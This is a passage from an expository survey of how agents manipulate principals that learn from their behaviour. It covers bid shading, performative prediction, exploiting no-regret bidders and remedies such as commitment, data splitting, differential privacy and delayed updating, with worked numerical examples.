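Buyers can also manipulate the data from which a seller estimates demand. Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet (2020), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, review how buyers do this to lower minimum prices, and *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) describes simple strategies that work even for buyers who know little about the game. Suppose a lone bidder's values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller records her bids before choosing a minimum price. If she bids honestly, the price will be 0.5 and she will gain an average of 0.125 per round. If she halves her bids while the seller is recording,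 the price will be 0.25 and her average gain will rise to 0.28, while the seller's average revenue will fall from 0.25 to 0.19.

An agent with a limited capacity to manipulate does limited harm. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, cap the total squared amount by which an agent departs from its short-sighted best response over T rounds. If the cap is C, the principal's worst-case loss grows in proportion to

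max{log T, min{C, T}}.

A simple learning rule achieves this rate, and no rule in the class they study can improve on it. The lower bound again depends on imitation, because if the principal could accurately tell two similar types apart, one would profit from copying the other. In one example, a little manipulation helped the principal because it reduced the bias in her estimates.

### A stable rule may not be the best one

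When behaviour changes after a new rule, the usual response is to retrain on the new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the effects of this retraining when predictions influence what they predict. For example, a bank that charges more interest to a borrower it considers risky makes default more likely. A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule again. It is performatively optimal if no other rule would do better, with each rule judged after people have responded to it.

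The paper's main example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p when the model predicts p. Starting from 0.5, retraining gives predictions of 0.7, 0.74 and 0.748, and settles at 0.75. That prediction is correct, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A prediction of 0.833 is wrong, since the coin then lands heads 76.7% of the time, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because the coin has become more predictable.

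In a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning about people from steering them. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at them never contradict the rule. The gap between a stable rule and the best rule can be much larger than in the coin example. The employer who treated her worker's effort as fixed ended up with a stable bonus of zero and no profit, although a higher bonus would have earned her more.

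Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved, and if a small change in the rule causes a small enough change in behaviour. Selfish players in the public goods game break the last condition because they switch behaviour at a single threshold. Even when retraining converges, it usually finds a stable rule rather than the best one. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) adds a correction term so that retraining settles on the best rule. *HCMD-zero* stops when the newest mechanism no longer beats earlier ones, which is also closer to a test of stability than of optimality.

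The basic theory also assumes that the same rule always produces the same behaviour. A patient buyer violates this assumption by refusing a price of 0.8 in the first round and accepting it in the last. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the theory relies on smooth responses instead of modelling what agents want. It is therefore better suited to large populations that react to the current rule than to a few agents trying to influence the next one.

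### Agents that are learning algorithms

A program that bids for a firm may use a no-regret learning algorithm, whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A seller can still exploit such a program. Suppose a good is worth 1 to the firm, and the program buys whenever its past purchases have earned a positive total. The seller gives the good away for 100 rounds, then charges 1.9. The program now loses 0.9 per purchase but keeps buying for over 100 more rounds, until its earlier gains are used up. By then the seller has collected about the full value of every unit, even though the program has done about as well as it would have by always buying or never buying.

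*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) aims to design learning algorithms for bidders that an auctioneer cannot exploit in this way. Such bidders are useful to a principal that wants to maximise social welfare, because manipulating the order of prices affects their behaviour less.

An agent that uses a learning algorithm can still manipulate the principal. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) models an agent that privately enters its value into a learning algorithm and commits to the strategy the algorithm produces. An agent whose real value is 1 could enter 0.5. The algorithm would then behave as it would for an agent whose real value is 0.5, so the principal could not detect the lie from the algorithm's behaviour.

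Learning programs can also learn to collude with each other. Tacchetti and colleagues describe simulations of repeated auctions in which collusion was more common when winners paid their own bids than when they paid the second-highest bid. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first kind of auction more competitive.

### A scheme in which both sides learn

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proposes a scheme for a principal and an agent who both learn as they interact. The agent's actions affect the principal's reward and the future state of their surroundings, and the principal can pay for particular actions. In the first phase, the principal searches for the smallest payment that makes the agent choose each action in each situation. She holds one payment fixed for a batch of episodes, then uses how often the agent takes the action to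 halve the range of possible payments. In the second phase, she offers these payments and uses reinforcement learning to decide which actions to buy. Helou proves that average welfare approaches the best possible level.

The proof assumes that the agent always earns nearly as much as its best policy would, whatever payments the principal offers. This rules out an agent that misleads the principal during the search. Suppose an agent needs a payment of 0.3 to take a cleaner action but behaves as if it needed 0.6. If the search takes ten batches of 100 rounds, turning down offers between 0.3 and 0.6 costs the agent at most 300. If the principal then pays 0.6 for the action in each of the next 9,000 rounds, the agent gains an extra 2,700.

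The overpayment itself only moves money from the principal to the agent, so it does not reduce welfare. But if the action is worth 0.5 to the principal, she will not pay 0.6 for it, and they forgo a joint gain of 0.2 per round.

Helou also assumes that the agent keeps returning to every situation, which fails if an action does permanent damage, such as wiping out a fish stock. Despite the paper's title, the theorem covers only one agent. The simulation used a fixed subsidy rather than the two-phase scheme. The subsidy led an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to pollute less, which raised welfare.

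### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to commit to a rule in advance. Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator who can commit does best to offer the same scheme in both periods and promise not to use what it learns in the first. A committed policy can also vary over time. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that a leader who can commit to such a policy raises her average payoff in most of the repeated games it considers.

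The promise has to cover how the principal will treat this particular agent. Amin and colleagues' seller commits to an algorithm, but a fully patient buyer can still defeat it because the algorithm responds to her behaviour. Freezing a network's weights is also not enough if the network has a memory or keeps updating an estimate of the agent's traits. Koster and colleagues' first public goods mechanism avoided this problem because it had no memory.

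By committing not to use what she learns, the principal gives up whatever she could have gained from it. In the opening example, when buyers are short-sighted, a fixed price earns 0.8 and learning would have earned 1.0. Agents also have to believe the promise. Freixas and colleagues note that a new planner may not feel bound by a predecessor's scheme, and that information may arrive later that would have been hard to write into the plan. A broken promise can hurt the principal too. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) shows that if she keeps some discretion, plans designed for full commitment can guarantee her no more than she would get without any communication.

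A principal that wants to keep learning can base its decisions about each group only on data from other groups. Amin and colleagues point out that buyers have no reason to lie if their prices depend only on earlier buyers. A seller could divide its customers at random into two halves and use each half's purchases to set the other half's price. It would have half as much data for each price and could not tailor prices to individuals. The method fails if there are only a few large buyers, if buyers in different halves collude, or if one buyer can open accounts in both halves.

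Pooling everyone's data reduces each agent's influence without removing it. Suppose one refusal costs a buyer 0.2 and lowers the price by 0.4/n in each of the next 100 rounds, where n is the number of buyers. Even a buyer who doesn't discount later rounds gains only 40/n, so refusing isn't worthwhile with more than 200 buyers. But the effect is rarely the same for every refusal. If the seller chooses between two prices, one refusal may occasionally change the choice and lower the price by the full 0.4.

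Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise, so that changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most eˣ, where a smaller x means more privacy. If the buyer's later payoffs lie between 0 and 100 in total, changing one decision can raise their expected value by at most 100 × (eˣ − 1). With an x of 0.001, this is about 0.1, less than the 0.2 the buyer loses by refusing. The noise also makes the results less accurate. To estimate the share of buyers who accept an offer, the standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1/(nx), where n is the number of buyers. With the same x, this is 0.001 for a million buyers but 0.1 for 10,000. Every further use of the same data weakens the privacy guarantee unless the principal adds more noise.

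Updating slowly can discourage agents from manipulating what the principal learns, if they are impatient. *Learning to Lead* delays the use of an agent's data so that the agent behaves almost as if only the current round mattered. Suppose a buyer values each round at 0.9 times the one before, and a refusal costs the buyer 0.2 but lowers the price by 0.4 permanently. The price cut is worth 3.6 to the buyer if it starts in the next round, but only 0.17 if it starts 30 rounds later, which is less than the refusal costs. With the paper's method, the principal's total loss over T rounds grows roughly with √T, even though she starts without knowing her own reward function or the agent's. The delay also makes her respond late to genuine changes.

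The necessary delay depends on how quickly agents discount later gains. Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are often impatient, since an advertisement aimed at someone who has just visited a shop's website soon loses its value. But if a firm discounts money by 10% a year, a gain must be delayed by about seven years to lose half its value.
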